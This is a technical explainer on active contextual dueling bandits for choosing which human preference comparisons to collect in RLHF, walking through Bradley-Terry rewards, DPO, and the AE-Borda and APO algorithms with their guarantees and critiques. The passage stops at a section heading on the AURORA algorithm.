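# Active contextual dueling bandits for learning from human preference comparisons in RLHF

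## Preference comparisons in RLHF and the dueling bandit model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Labellers are slow and expensive, and training usually takes tens of thousands of judgements. The active contextual dueling bandit is a mathematical model of how to learn from fewer. In it, a learning algorithm picks a prompt and two candidate responses, finds out which one a labeller prefers, and uses the answer to choose the next comparison. A "bandit" is a slot machine, and in a bandit problem a gambler can find out which machines pay only by playing them. "Dueling" means that the algorithm sees options compared in pairs, "contextual" that the best option depends on the prompt, and "active" that the algorithm may pick the prompt too.

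### Why labellers compare, and what it costs

People are poor at giving absolute scores, and one labeller's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5. They are more reliable when they choose which of two things they prefer. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, conference version 2009, journal version 2012) makes this case for search results and the taste of food, where quality has no natural scale but a preference is easy to state. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good answer.

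Preference comparisons are still expensive to collect. To build InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for 33,000 prompts, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Labellers ranked four to nine responses at once to speed up collection. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million, although comparisons from the same ranking provide much of the same information.

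The cost and time per comparison vary widely with the task. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, each comparison cost between 10 and 70 cents and took between ten seconds and five minutes, and the team completed 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates a cost of 1.30 to 1.55 dollars by dividing a rough figure for the labour cost of a 2022 data collection by its number of samples. In the experiments of *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), evaluators needed just under a minute to judge an ordinary helpfulness or harmlessness item. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took about seven minutes (419 seconds) to make a simple A-or-B choice, with deliberately hard questions and two long answers to read.

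According to Banerjee and colleagues, a language model can do the same job for one or two cents, including generating the responses. At every budget where they tested both, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. On summarization, even $13,000 worth of human data did not match the synthetic data. However, a language model also judged these comparisons, and its judgments were checked only on a small sample (two authors, 50 comparisons per task), so the results are weaker evidence of what people would prefer than the margins suggest. Where a simulated labeller is good enough, choosing queries carefully saves little money. The economic case for active collection therefore depends on labels that must come from people, especially experts. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, single out safety, health and science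 as areas where this applies.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of comparisons matters as well as their number. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* experiments, 12 million uncurated pairs added almost nothing to a reward model's performance, while curated pairs improved it steadily. This support is indirect at best, because curating pairs differs from choosing which comparisons to request.

### The standard pipeline

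RLHF starts from a language model that has already gone through pre-training on a large body of text. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, a step they call supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT this meant about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations by labellers. The outcome is the reference policy. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that picks an action in each situation; here it is simply the language model.)

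To collect comparisons, developers then take prompts from a pool, sample two or more responses to each from the fine-tuned model, and ask labellers which is better.

Turning those answers into scores takes an assumption about how labellers choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response *a* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward r(x, a), and that the chance of a labeller preferring *a* to *a′* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

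P(a beats a′ | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, a′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Labellers in this model therefore make mistakes, and they make them more often when the two rewards are closer. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore determine the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, but not whether the responses to one prompt are better than those to another.

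Developers next fit a reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Writing a⁺ for the preferred response, a⁻ for the rejected one and r̂ for the model's score, they minimize the average over all comparisons of the log-loss:

−log σ(r̂(x, a⁺) − r̂(x, a⁻))

The loss is about 0.05 if the reward model scores the preferred response 3 points above the other, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below. Confident errors therefore contribute the most to the loss, and training adjusts the scores to remove them.

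The last step is to train the language model, or policy π, to produce responses that score well without straying far from the reference policy:

maximize E[r̂(x, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for this movement. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only a certain range of responses, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. Without the penalty, the policy tends to produce responses outside that range or to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual optimizer is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the process, though most of the comparison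 data for InstructGPT came from the supervised models.

### DPO and its implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any reward r:

π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) · exp(r(x, a) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean adding up over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can also run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

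r(x, a) = β log [π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, it cancels. Putting what remains into the log-loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

−log σ(β log [π(a⁺ | x) / π_ref(a⁺ | x)] − β log [π(a⁻ | x) / π_ref(a⁻ | x)])

This is the reward-model loss with β log [π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)] in place of the score. That quantity, called the implicit reward, is high if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference policy. With β at 0.1, if the preferred response's implicit reward is 1 higher than the rejected one's, its likelihood relative to the rejected response has grown about 22,000-fold. Changes this large are possible because a response can run to hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words), and small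 changes in the probability of each token multiply.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order. The original experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. The method is still in use; Banerjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO in their 2026 comparison of human and synthetic data.

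### From slot machines to duels

In the ordinary bandit problem, a learner chooses one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds. It receives a reward, say between 0 and 1, for the arm it chose, but doesn't see the rewards the other arms would have given. The learner must balance choosing the arm that looks best, to get the most immediate reward, against trying other arms that may turn out to be better.

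Yue and colleagues studied a bandit problem in which the learner picks two arms and observes only which one wins, not a payoff for either. Arm *b* beats arm *b′* with probability 1/2 + ε(b, b′). Their motivating example is a search engine choosing among K ranking methods. The engine can mix the results of two methods on one page, and users' clicks show which method they prefer. They assume that the arms have a true order from best to worst and that win probabilities vary regularly along it. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both conditions.

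Their algorithm keeps one arm as its candidate and plays it against all the others in turn. It discards an arm once it is confident that the arm is worse, and replaces the candidate when another arm proves better. When only one arm is left, it plays that arm against itself for all the remaining rounds. This is ideal for a search engine, because users then get the best results every time, but it would waste money for someone paying for labels, because comparing two identical options provides no information.

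*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) adds contexts to the dueling bandit model. In each round, the environment draws a context and a hidden table of preference probabilities. The learner sees the context, chooses two actions and observes which wins. It needs a policy, a rule giving an action for each context, instead of a single best arm. Because a population's preferences can be cyclic, the paper seeks a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy. In one of its two scenarios, "explore-then-exploit", the learner experiments for a fixed number of rounds before handing over a policy. This is close to RLHF, except that the environment still picks the contexts.

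Char, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bayesian Optimization*, removed that restriction for problems with numerical rewards. Their learner chooses both which task to work on and what to try, as an engineer with a simulator can. One application was controlling tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines used in nuclear fusion research. They also reported that choosing tasks actively can do "more harm than good" if the learner's model of the reward poorly captures differences in difficulty between tasks.

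In a workshop paper, *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023) brought the two strands together, with RLHF as their leading example. They observed that prompts for labelling are normally sampled uniformly, even though the developer controls both the prompts and the responses, and that only the policy's later performance matters, not the quality of the responses shown during labelling. They called this separation of learning from deployment "offline", which is awkward because machine learning researchers usually use that word for training on a fixed dataset. The full paper by Mehta and colleagues uses the term *active* contextual dueling bandit instead.

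Formally, the problem consists of a set of contexts X, a set of actions A and a preference function f. In round t, the learner selects a context x_t and two actions, a_t and a′_t. It then observes a random label that equals 1 with probability f(x_t, a_t, a′_t), meaning that a_t won, and 0 otherwise. The function f applies a fixed link function to the difference between the two actions' unknown rewards. If the link function is logistic, f is again the Bradley-Terry model. After T rounds, the learner outputs a policy, and only that policy is evaluated.

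| In RLHF | In the bandit model |
|---|---|
| Prompt or conversation so far | Context |
| Candidate response | Action |
| A labeller's choice between two responses | Outcome of a duel |
| Quality, as labellers judge it | Unknown reward function |
| Labelling budget | Number of rounds, if every round has a label |
| Language model after preference training | Final policy |

The dueling bandit model fits RLHF imperfectly. Its policy selects one action for each context, while a language model assigns probability to many responses, and the bandit model has no KL penalty. Its action set would also have to include every possible string of text, which no algorithm can search directly.

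Ouyang and colleagues describe the final optimization step of RLHF as a bandit environment, which presents a random prompt, receives a response and returns a score from the reward model. This is an ordinary contextual bandit with numerical rewards, and no person gives feedback at this step. The dueling bandit model applies to the earlier stage, when labellers compare responses.

### What the learner may choose

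Standard RLHF does not use the data collected so far to pick the next query. A learner could use that data to choose the prompt, choose the pair of responses, or decide whether to ask for a label.

Choosing which prompts to label makes most sense when developers have a large pool and can afford to label only a fraction of it. The model already predicts people's judgements well on some prompts but still has something to learn from others. According to Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, most practical implementations ignore this difference and pick prompts uniformly at random.

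The choice of pair also affects how much the learner gains from a label. A label helps when the reward difference between the two responses is uncertain for lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). If one response is excellent and the other terrible, the outcome is predictable and the label adds little. If the learner already knows that the two are about equally good, the outcome is random and the label adds nothing. AE-Borda, from Mehta and colleagues, selects the prompt and one response and draws the other response at random, while APO, from Das and colleagues, selects the prompt and both responses.

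Deciding whether to ask for a label matters more when the learner cannot choose the contexts. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that receives contexts one by one, possibly from an adversary. It must choose two actions every time, but it can decline to consult the expert when the data so far leave no doubt about the best action. With a fixed budget, declining a label is much the same as passing over a prompt, since both leave that prompt unlabelled. In practice, though, a learner with a pool can rank all the prompts before requesting any labels, whereas one facing a stream has to decide on each prompt as it arrives.

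Some researchers also choose which labeller answers each query. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLHF as a problem in the statistical design of experiments and discusses models in which each labeller has a separate reliability parameter, so the value of a query depends on who answers it.

### Three measures of success

The suboptimality gap is the reward that the final policy gives up against the best action. The main theorems take the context where the loss is greatest:

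gap(π) = max over x of [max over a of r(x, a) − r(x, π(x))]

Suppose that a policy picks the best response to 999 prompts out of 1,000 and loses 2 points of reward on the remaining one. Its worst-case gap is 2, but its average loss is only 0.002. A small worst-case gap guarantees a small average loss, but not the reverse. The worst-case criterion suits algorithms that choose their prompts, because they can search for the ones where the policy does badly. It is less clearly suited to developing a general assistant, since users' prompts follow some distribution and a failure on a rare prompt may matter little. Experiments on language models mostly report average win rates, so their results can differ from those of a theorem about the worst prompt even when both are correct.

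Cumulative regret counts what the learner loses along the way. With a_t and a′_t for the two actions of round *t* and a best action for each context, it is

regret = Σ over t of [(r(x_t, best) − r(x_t, a_t)) + (r(x_t, best) − r(x_t, a′_t))]

Sekhari and colleagues state it for general preference functions. It takes this form when preference depends on the difference in rewards. Rounds without a label also count.

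Query complexity is the number of rounds in which the learner requests a label. A learner can minimize it by never requesting one, so it is informative only alongside a measure of how good the learner's choices are.

When developers train a system before deploying it, the suitable measure is the suboptimality gap for a given number of labels, or conversely the query complexity of reaching a given gap. A paid labeller who reads a bad answer loses only time, and the comparison may still be useful. Minimizing cumulative regret discourages showing such answers and eventually favors comparing the best response with itself. Regret is the right measure when the comparisons come from live users, who have to accept the answers they are shown.

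### A way of collecting data, compatible with any way of training on it

The dueling bandit model concerns which comparisons to collect, so it can be combined with reward modelling or DPO, which use the comparisons afterwards. Either method can follow active or passive collection. Das and colleagues fit a reward model to actively chosen comparisons, while Mehta and colleagues train with DPO on theirs.

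Standard RLHF is the passive case of the same model. Prompts are contexts, responses are actions and labels are the outcomes of duels, but the queries are sampled uniformly and every one gets a label. Rafailov and colleagues note that a contextual dueling bandit receives labels as it goes, while preference training typically uses a fixed batch. Repeating the pipeline with fresh comparisons, as Ouyang and colleagues describe, falls in between, because the responses then come from a better policy but no one scores the possible queries to find the most useful.

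An experiment that measures the value of active selection has to hold the training method fixed and change only how the comparisons are chosen. If an active learner trained with DPO beats a passive one trained with a reward model and PPO, the advantage could come from either the selection or the training method. In their language-model experiments, Mehta and colleagues use DPO for both the active learner and the uniform-sampling baseline.

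## Proofs about choosing prompts and responses

For each duel, AE-Borda and APO both choose the prompt where their estimates are most uncertain, and each has a theorem that bounds the worst-case suboptimality gap after T duels. They measure uncertainty differently, and their theorems rest on different assumptions about the reward.

### Scoring one response at a time

A duel involves two responses, so its outcome says nothing about either one alone. Mehta and colleagues get around this by scoring a response on how often it would beat a random opponent. Their contextual Borda function is

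f_r(x, a) = average over a′ of P(a beats a′ | x)

where a′ runs over every possible response to the prompt with equal weight, including *a* itself. They credit the version without contexts to Xu, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Zeroth Order Non-convex optimization with Dueling-Choice Bandits*, who studied a learner that can either duel two points or measure one directly.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 5, 4 and 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best response wins 50% of the time against itself, 73% against the second and 99.3% against the third, so its Borda value, the average of these, is 0.74. The other two have values of 0.58 and 0.17, so the Borda values put the responses in the same order as the rewards. This always happens when the probability of preferring one response to another is an increasing link function of the difference in their rewards, because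 a response with a higher reward then has a better chance against every opponent. A learner can therefore find the response with the highest reward by looking for the one with the highest Borda value.

Borda values are easy to estimate. If the learner draws a response's opponent at random and records 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the label equals the response's Borda value on average. Each duel is then a noisy measurement of that value, so the learner can use standard regression methods without knowing the link function.

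AE-Borda uses kernel ridge regression to predict the Borda value of a prompt-response pair from the labels of similar pairs, where the kernel measures how similar two pairs are. The regression gives a prediction μ_t(x, a) and an uncertainty s_t(x, a), which is small near the pairs already queried and large far from them. The algorithm combines the two into an interval for each pair, μ_t(x, a) ± β_t · s_t(x, a), where β_t is large enough that, with high probability, all the intervals contain the true values simultaneously.

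### How AE-Borda picks a duel

After some initial duels at random, AE-Borda repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt, find the highest upper bound of any response and the highest lower bound of any response. Pick the prompt where the difference between the two is largest.
2. For that prompt, pick the response with the highest upper bound.
3. Draw the opponent uniformly at random, get the label and refit the regression.

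The final policy gives each prompt the response with the highest lower bound from any round. The method therefore uses optimistic estimates to collect data and pessimistic ones to choose the final policy. Li, Mehta and colleagues (2022) developed the rule for choosing prompts in *Near-optimal Policy Identification in Active Reinforcement Learning*, for control problems with a simulator and numerical rewards. Their goal was a policy that is close to optimal from every starting state, which corresponds here to one that is close to optimal on every prompt.

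Here is an example with two prompts and two responses to each:

| | Interval for response 1 | Interval for response 2 | Highest upper bound | Highest lower bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

AE-Borda queries prompt 2 and enters response 2 in the duel. A learner that chose the most uncertain response would query response 2 for prompt 1, which has the widest interval in the table. AE-Borda does not, because that response has a value of at most 0.60 and the alternative has a value of at least 0.65, so more data would narrow the interval without changing the policy.

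The difference in the last column is also an upper bound on the Borda value that the current policy loses on each prompt. If learning stopped now, the policy would choose response 1 for prompt 2. That response has a Borda value of at least 0.40, and no response to the prompt has a value above 0.75, so the loss is at most 0.35. The loss on prompt 1 is at most 0.10.

### The guarantee for AE-Borda

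The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the reward and the Borda function are both smooth. Formally, both belong to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and their norms in that space are at most a known constant B. Rougher functions have larger norms.

The second assumption is that, for some constant L₁, the gap in reward between the best response and any other is at most L₁ times the gap in Borda value. In the example with rewards 5, 4 and 0, L₁ is 8.8, because the worst response is 5 below the best in reward but only 0.57 below it in Borda value. Mehta and colleagues write that the assumption holds if the link function's Lipschitz constant is at least 1/L₁. This can't be quite right, because a Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on a function's slope and the argument needs a lower bound. The logistic function's slope approaches zero on both sides, so it has a positive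 lower bound only if the rewards are bounded.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ O( (L₁ / √T) · (B + Φ_T · √log(1/δ)) )

Φ_T is the maximum information gain, the most that T noisy observations could reveal about the function. It grows slowly if the function is smooth, because each observation then helps predict many others.

The proof first uses L₁ to convert the policy's loss in reward into a loss in Borda value. If all the intervals are correct, the Borda loss on any prompt is at most the difference between that prompt's highest upper bound and highest lower bound, as in the table. The algorithm queries the prompt where this difference is largest, so that difference limits the loss on every prompt, including the ones it has never queried. The difference at the queried prompt is no larger than the width of the interval for the response the algorithm enters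 in the duel.

This holds in each round, so the final loss is at most the average width over all T rounds. The widths can't stay large, because each query narrows the intervals around it. More exactly, the sum of their squared uncertainties is at most a constant times Φ_T, which makes the average shrink roughly as 1/√T. (The last line of the proof multiplies B by √Φ_T, a factor missing from the stated theorem. For a fixed B this doesn't affect the overall rate.)

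The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends heavily on the kernel. For a linear kernel in *d* dimensions, the gap is of order L₁ · d · log T / √T. For the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth nonlinear functions, it is of order L₁ · (log T)^(d+1) / √T. With ten dimensions, far fewer than language models use to represent text, 10,000 duels and all the constants set to 1, the first expression is about 0.9 and the second about 400 million. The second bound eventually goes to zero, but it is too large to be informative for any practical number of duels.

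### APO and the uncertainty of a comparison

APO, the algorithm of Das and colleagues, assumes that the reward is linear in known features:

r(x, a) = φ(x, a) · θ*

The vector φ(x, a) describes the prompt and response with *d* numbers. It can be the output of a pre-trained language model with its last layer removed. The learner must estimate the *d* weights in θ*.

Only differences matter in a duel, so write z for φ(x, a) − φ(x, a′). Under the Bradley-Terry model, *a* wins with probability σ(z · θ*). The learner estimates θ* by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimizing the usual log-loss for reward models, and keeps track of what it has learned in a matrix:

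H = λI + Σ over past duels of σ′(z_s · θ̂) z_s z_sᵀ

Each duel adds information about the direction of its own feature difference z_s. The weight σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. It equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of a win, so a duel with a predictable outcome adds little. The term λI keeps the matrix invertible at the start. The uncertainty of a possible duel is then

b(x, a, a′) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

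which is large if z points in a direction that earlier duels have left unexplored. APO computes this for every prompt and every pair of responses and queries the combination with the highest value. At the end, it averages the estimates of θ* from all the rounds and gives each prompt the response with the highest estimated reward.

APO and AE-Borda measure uncertainty about different quantities. APO selects the comparison that would give the most information about θ*, regardless of whether either response could be the best. This makes sense in a linear model because all prompts share the same weights, so comparing two mediocre responses to one prompt can improve the choice of response to another.

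If θ* has length at most S and the features have length at most 1, the theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ C · γ_T · √(S · log(1 + T/(λκd)) · κd/T)

Here C is a constant and γ_T is proportional to S · √(d log(ST/d) + log(T/δ)). Ignoring logarithms, the gap is of order S^(3/2) · d · √(κ/T), where κ is discussed below.

The proof for APO resembles the one for AE-Borda. The policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward, so if it picks wrongly, the loss is at most the error in the estimated reward difference between that response and the best one. That error is at most the uncertainty of a duel between the two, multiplied by the error in the estimate of θ*. APO always queries the most uncertain duel, so the uncertainty of each query bounds that of every other duel. These uncertainties shrink as APO makes more queries, and averaging them again gives a rate of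 1/√T.

### Kappa, the price of predictable answers

The factor κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over all prompts, pairs of responses and permitted values of θ. It measures how uninformative a label can be:

| Difference in reward | Chance that the better response wins | 1/σ′ | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 12 |
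| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 148 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* why large reward differences cause trouble. If the true and estimated rewards both put one response far ahead of the other, they predict almost the same labels even when they disagree about how far ahead it is. Differences of 5 and 10 imply win rates of 99.3% and 99.995%, so it takes hundreds of labels to tell them apart.

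κ grows exponentially with the reward scale. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that rewards between −5 and 5 already allow a κ above 22,000. Such differences in reward are plausible for language models. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), one response is commonly strictly better than another, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a very large difference in reward, and bounds that grow exponentially with the reward scale then become uninformative.

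Das and colleagues present APO's √κ factor as an improvement on AE-Borda, whose bound they describe as linear in κ. Halving a gap takes four times as many labels, so the number of labels needed to reach a given gap grows with κ under APO's bound and with κ² under a linear one. At a reward difference of 5, κ is 150 and κ² is about 23,000. However, AE-Borda's bound contains L₁, which equals κ only in the worst case. In the example with rewards 5, 4 and 0, L₁ is 8.8, while κ is 150 and √κ is 12. AE-Borda has the smaller factor there because a random opponent is often a close enough match for the label to be informative.

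Das and colleagues also believe that √κ is unavoidable. Earlier research on logistic bandits (where the learner gets a yes-or-no outcome for one action) removed κ from the leading term of its bounds, but it measured losses in probability. Das and colleagues argue that measuring them in reward brings the factor back. Two papers from September 2026, one by Zhang and colleagues and one by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, weaken this argument. Both measure losses in reward and prove bounds on cumulative regret with no κ in the leading term. Their algorithms favor pairs in which both responses look good. As learning proceeds, the responses in such pairs have similar rewards, so the labels stay informative.

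These results may help less at realistic budgets than the leading terms suggest, since κ remains in a term that grows more slowly with T. With every other factor set to 1, the bound of Ben Yahmed and colleagues on the average loss per round is 1/√T + κ/T, and the matching expression for APO is √(κ/T). For κ = 22,000 and T = 100,000 duels, these come to 0.22 and 0.47, a twofold improvement, while the leading terms alone differ by a factor of 148. The new bounds also don't apply to APO's problem, because Zhang and colleagues assume the learner doesn't choose the prompts, Ben Yahmed and colleagues have no prompts, and cumulative regret doesn't measure the loss on the worst prompt. Whether √κ is necessary for APO's problem remains open.

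### A problem where uniform sampling fails

Das and colleagues also prove a negative result about passive learning, because an upper bound for an active learner doesn't show that a passive one would do worse. They construct a problem on which a learner that samples prompts uniformly very probably ends up with a bad policy for one of the prompts.

The problem has N prompts with two responses each, and the first response is always better by the same amount. The prompts differ only in their features. On N − 1 ordinary prompts, the feature difference between the two responses is (1, 0). On one odd prompt, it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are

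θ* = α · (1/2, √3/2)

so the first response is ahead by α/2 on every prompt.

A learner that has seen only ordinary prompts has evidence about the first weight and none about the second. If every label has favored the first response, the likelihood increases with the first weight, so the maximum-likelihood estimate with length at most α is (α, 0). A policy using this estimate picks the right response on every ordinary prompt. On the odd prompt, the estimate predicts a difference of −α/2, so the policy picks the wrong response.

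Das and colleagues set α to 2 · ln(N − 1), which makes the labels almost perfectly reliable. With N = 10,000 prompts and T = 100 labels, the reward difference is about 9.2, and the labeller picks the better response 99.99% of the time. A hundred uniform draws miss the odd prompt with probability 0.99, and all hundred labels favor the better response with probability 0.99. The learner therefore gets the odd prompt wrong with probability 0.98 and loses 9.2 in reward there.

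The loss averaged over all 10,000 prompts is about 0.0009, so the example shows a weakness of uniform sampling only under the worst-case measure. The example also applies only when the budget is small compared with the pool, as Das and colleagues assume. With about 23,000 labels, uniform sampling has a 90% chance of drawing the odd prompt at least once.

APO finds it almost immediately. The practical version of the algorithm replaces H with a simpler matrix, V = λI + Σ z_s z_sᵀ, which leaves out the weights σ′. With λ = 1, all prompts start with an uncertainty of 1, so if the learner breaks ties at random, its first query will almost certainly be an ordinary prompt. That query doubles the entry of V for the first direction and leaves the second unchanged. The uncertainties become

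- ordinary prompts: √(1/2) ≈ 0.71
- odd prompt: √((1/4)/2 + 3/4) ≈ 0.94

and the odd prompt comes next. If the labeller picks the better response both times, which has a probability of 0.9998, the maximum-likelihood estimate with the same length limit is exactly θ*. Two well-chosen labels solve a problem that a hundred random ones usually fail to solve.

The example favors APO in one respect, because the odd prompt has unusual features and the learner has access to every prompt's features before it requests any labels. If the prompt's features had been ordinary, APO would have had no more basis for querying it than a uniform learner.

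APO's theorem doesn't explain its success here either. In this problem κ is at least 10,000, so with two features and 100 labels the factor √(κd/T) alone is about 14, more than the loss of 9.2 that it is meant to limit. The rule can evidently work well where the bound is useless. The practical rule also makes no use of the answers. V depends only on which duels the learner has queried, so with fixed features it could plan the entire sequence before collecting a single label. (The theoretical rule uses the labels only through the weights σ′.)

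### The random opponent

Das and colleagues make three criticisms of AE-Borda. The most important in practice is that labellers will almost always prefer the chosen response to a randomly selected one, so their labels provide little information.

The problem gets worse if the prompt in the example with rewards 5, 4 and 0 has 98 nonsense responses with reward 0 instead of one. The two good responses then have Borda values of 0.986 and 0.970, because both beat nonsense nearly every time. With random opponents, it takes about 350 duels, split equally between the two, before the difference in their win rates is as large as its standard error. If the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about four duels are enough for its win rate to differ from 50% by one standard error. The theorem accounts for this with a weaker guarantee, since L₁ rises from 8.8 to 64.

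Mehta and colleagues concede the point for language models, where nearly all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and their version for that setting draws opponents from a model's own responses instead. But in problems with a modest number of reasonable actions, choosing the opponent at random makes the label an unbiased measurement of a Borda value. APO lacks this simplicity and relies on the logistic link function and the linear reward being correct.

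In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) criticize how both algorithms, including APO, choose responses. They argue that comparing poor responses gives less information about which response is best. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, adapts APO's method of choosing the prompt. It then compares the response with the highest estimated reward against a second response that has either a high upper confidence bound or a high randomly sampled score. A neural network estimates the reward, so the reward no longer has to be linear.

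They prove that the worst-case gap shrinks as √(d̃/T), where d̃ is an effective dimension, and say that this is faster than the earlier bounds by a factor of √(d̃ log T). But their key inequality contains the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the feature differences, and it gives no bound if that eigenvalue is zero, which happens when the feature differences leave some direction unexplored. APO's theorem doesn't require this eigenvalue to be positive.

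Good actions also aren't always the most informative. *Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and Ayoub, 2026) studies logistic bandits with direct yes-or-no feedback, in which the learner explores for T rounds and then commits to a single action. The information an action provides depends on the slope of the logistic function at its reward, so the learner finds out little from an excellent action that almost always succeeds. Some of the problems in the paper become substantially easier when the learner has access to informative actions with low rewards. In a duel, two excellent responses can be evenly matched, so comparing them can still be informative. But comparing two evenly matched poor responses can be just as informative about the weights of a linear reward, which is the argument for ignoring quality, as APO does. If the features contain little information about how prompts are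 related, what the learner finds out about poor responses doesn't carry over to other responses, and Verma and colleagues have the better argument.

### Two functions in one class

The second criticism is that AE-Borda assumes the reward and the Borda function belong to the same class of functions. If the reward is linear in the features, the Borda function generally isn't, because it passes reward differences through the logistic curve and averages the results. With rewards of 0, 4 and 5, the Borda value rises per unit of reward by about 0.10 between 0 and 4 and 0.16 between 4 and 5, so no linear function fits all three points.

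Das and colleagues note that the assumption would hold trivially if every prompt-response pair had its own feature. But 10,000 prompts with ten responses each would then require 100,000 weights, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of weights. A label for one pair would also give no information about any other pair.

Mehta and colleagues had called the assumption "not ideal" in their workshop paper. To see how much it matters, they sampled 1,000 random reward functions for each of six combinations of context and action dimensions and estimated the norms of each reward function and its Borda function. The Borda function had the smaller norm in only 16% of cases with a one-dimensional action and no context, 89% with one dimension each for context and action, and 100% in the four larger settings.

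This only partly answers the criticism. It suggests that a bound B large enough for the reward is usually large enough for the Borda function too, at least for smooth random functions of this kind. It can't establish that the Borda function belongs to the class, because the estimate comes from a regularized fit to 1,000 sampled points, and such a fit produces a finite norm whether or not the function belongs. The objection still applies to linear rewards, the case Das and colleagues had in mind. A flexible kernel makes the assumption more plausible, but the much weaker bound for nonlinear functions then applies.

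### Borda winners and Condorcet winners

Das and colleagues also argue that AE-Borda is held to a weaker benchmark than APO. APO's policy has to match the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other one head to head. They write that AE-Borda's policy only has to match the Borda winner, the response with the best average record against random opponents, and that a Condorcet winner is always a Borda winner but not the reverse.

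This criticism does not apply to the model that both papers use, because in that model the response with the highest reward is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. In any case, Mehta and colleagues define the suboptimality gap by the reward and use the Borda function only as an intermediate step, so their benchmark is the same as APO's.

The Condorcet and Borda winners can differ if preferences don't come from a single reward. Suppose that A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and that B always beats C. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others more than half the time. But B is the Borda winner because its average win rate is 0.66, compared with 0.51 for A (counting a 50% win rate against itself for each). An algorithm that maximizes the Borda function would settle on B, even though labelers prefer A to B slightly more than half the time.

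For such preferences, Das and colleagues generalize their algorithm to APO-Gen. It assumes no reward, only that each prompt has a response that beats or ties with all the others. It discards responses once the data show that another one beats them, compares the most uncertain pair among those that remain, and stops querying a prompt when only one is left. Its guarantee is weaker because it cannot use the logistic function. When applied to Bradley-Terry preferences, APO-Gen has a gap of order κd/√T, the same linear dependence on κ that Das and colleagues criticize in AE-Borda.

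## Proofs about when to ask for a label and whether exploration is needed

A service that collects preferences from live users can't choose its prompts, but it can decide whether to request a label for each pair of responses it shows. The AURORA algorithm requests one if the best response is still in doubt, while APPO does so if its estimate of the difference between the two responses is too uncertain.

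### AURORA: asking while the best response is in doubt

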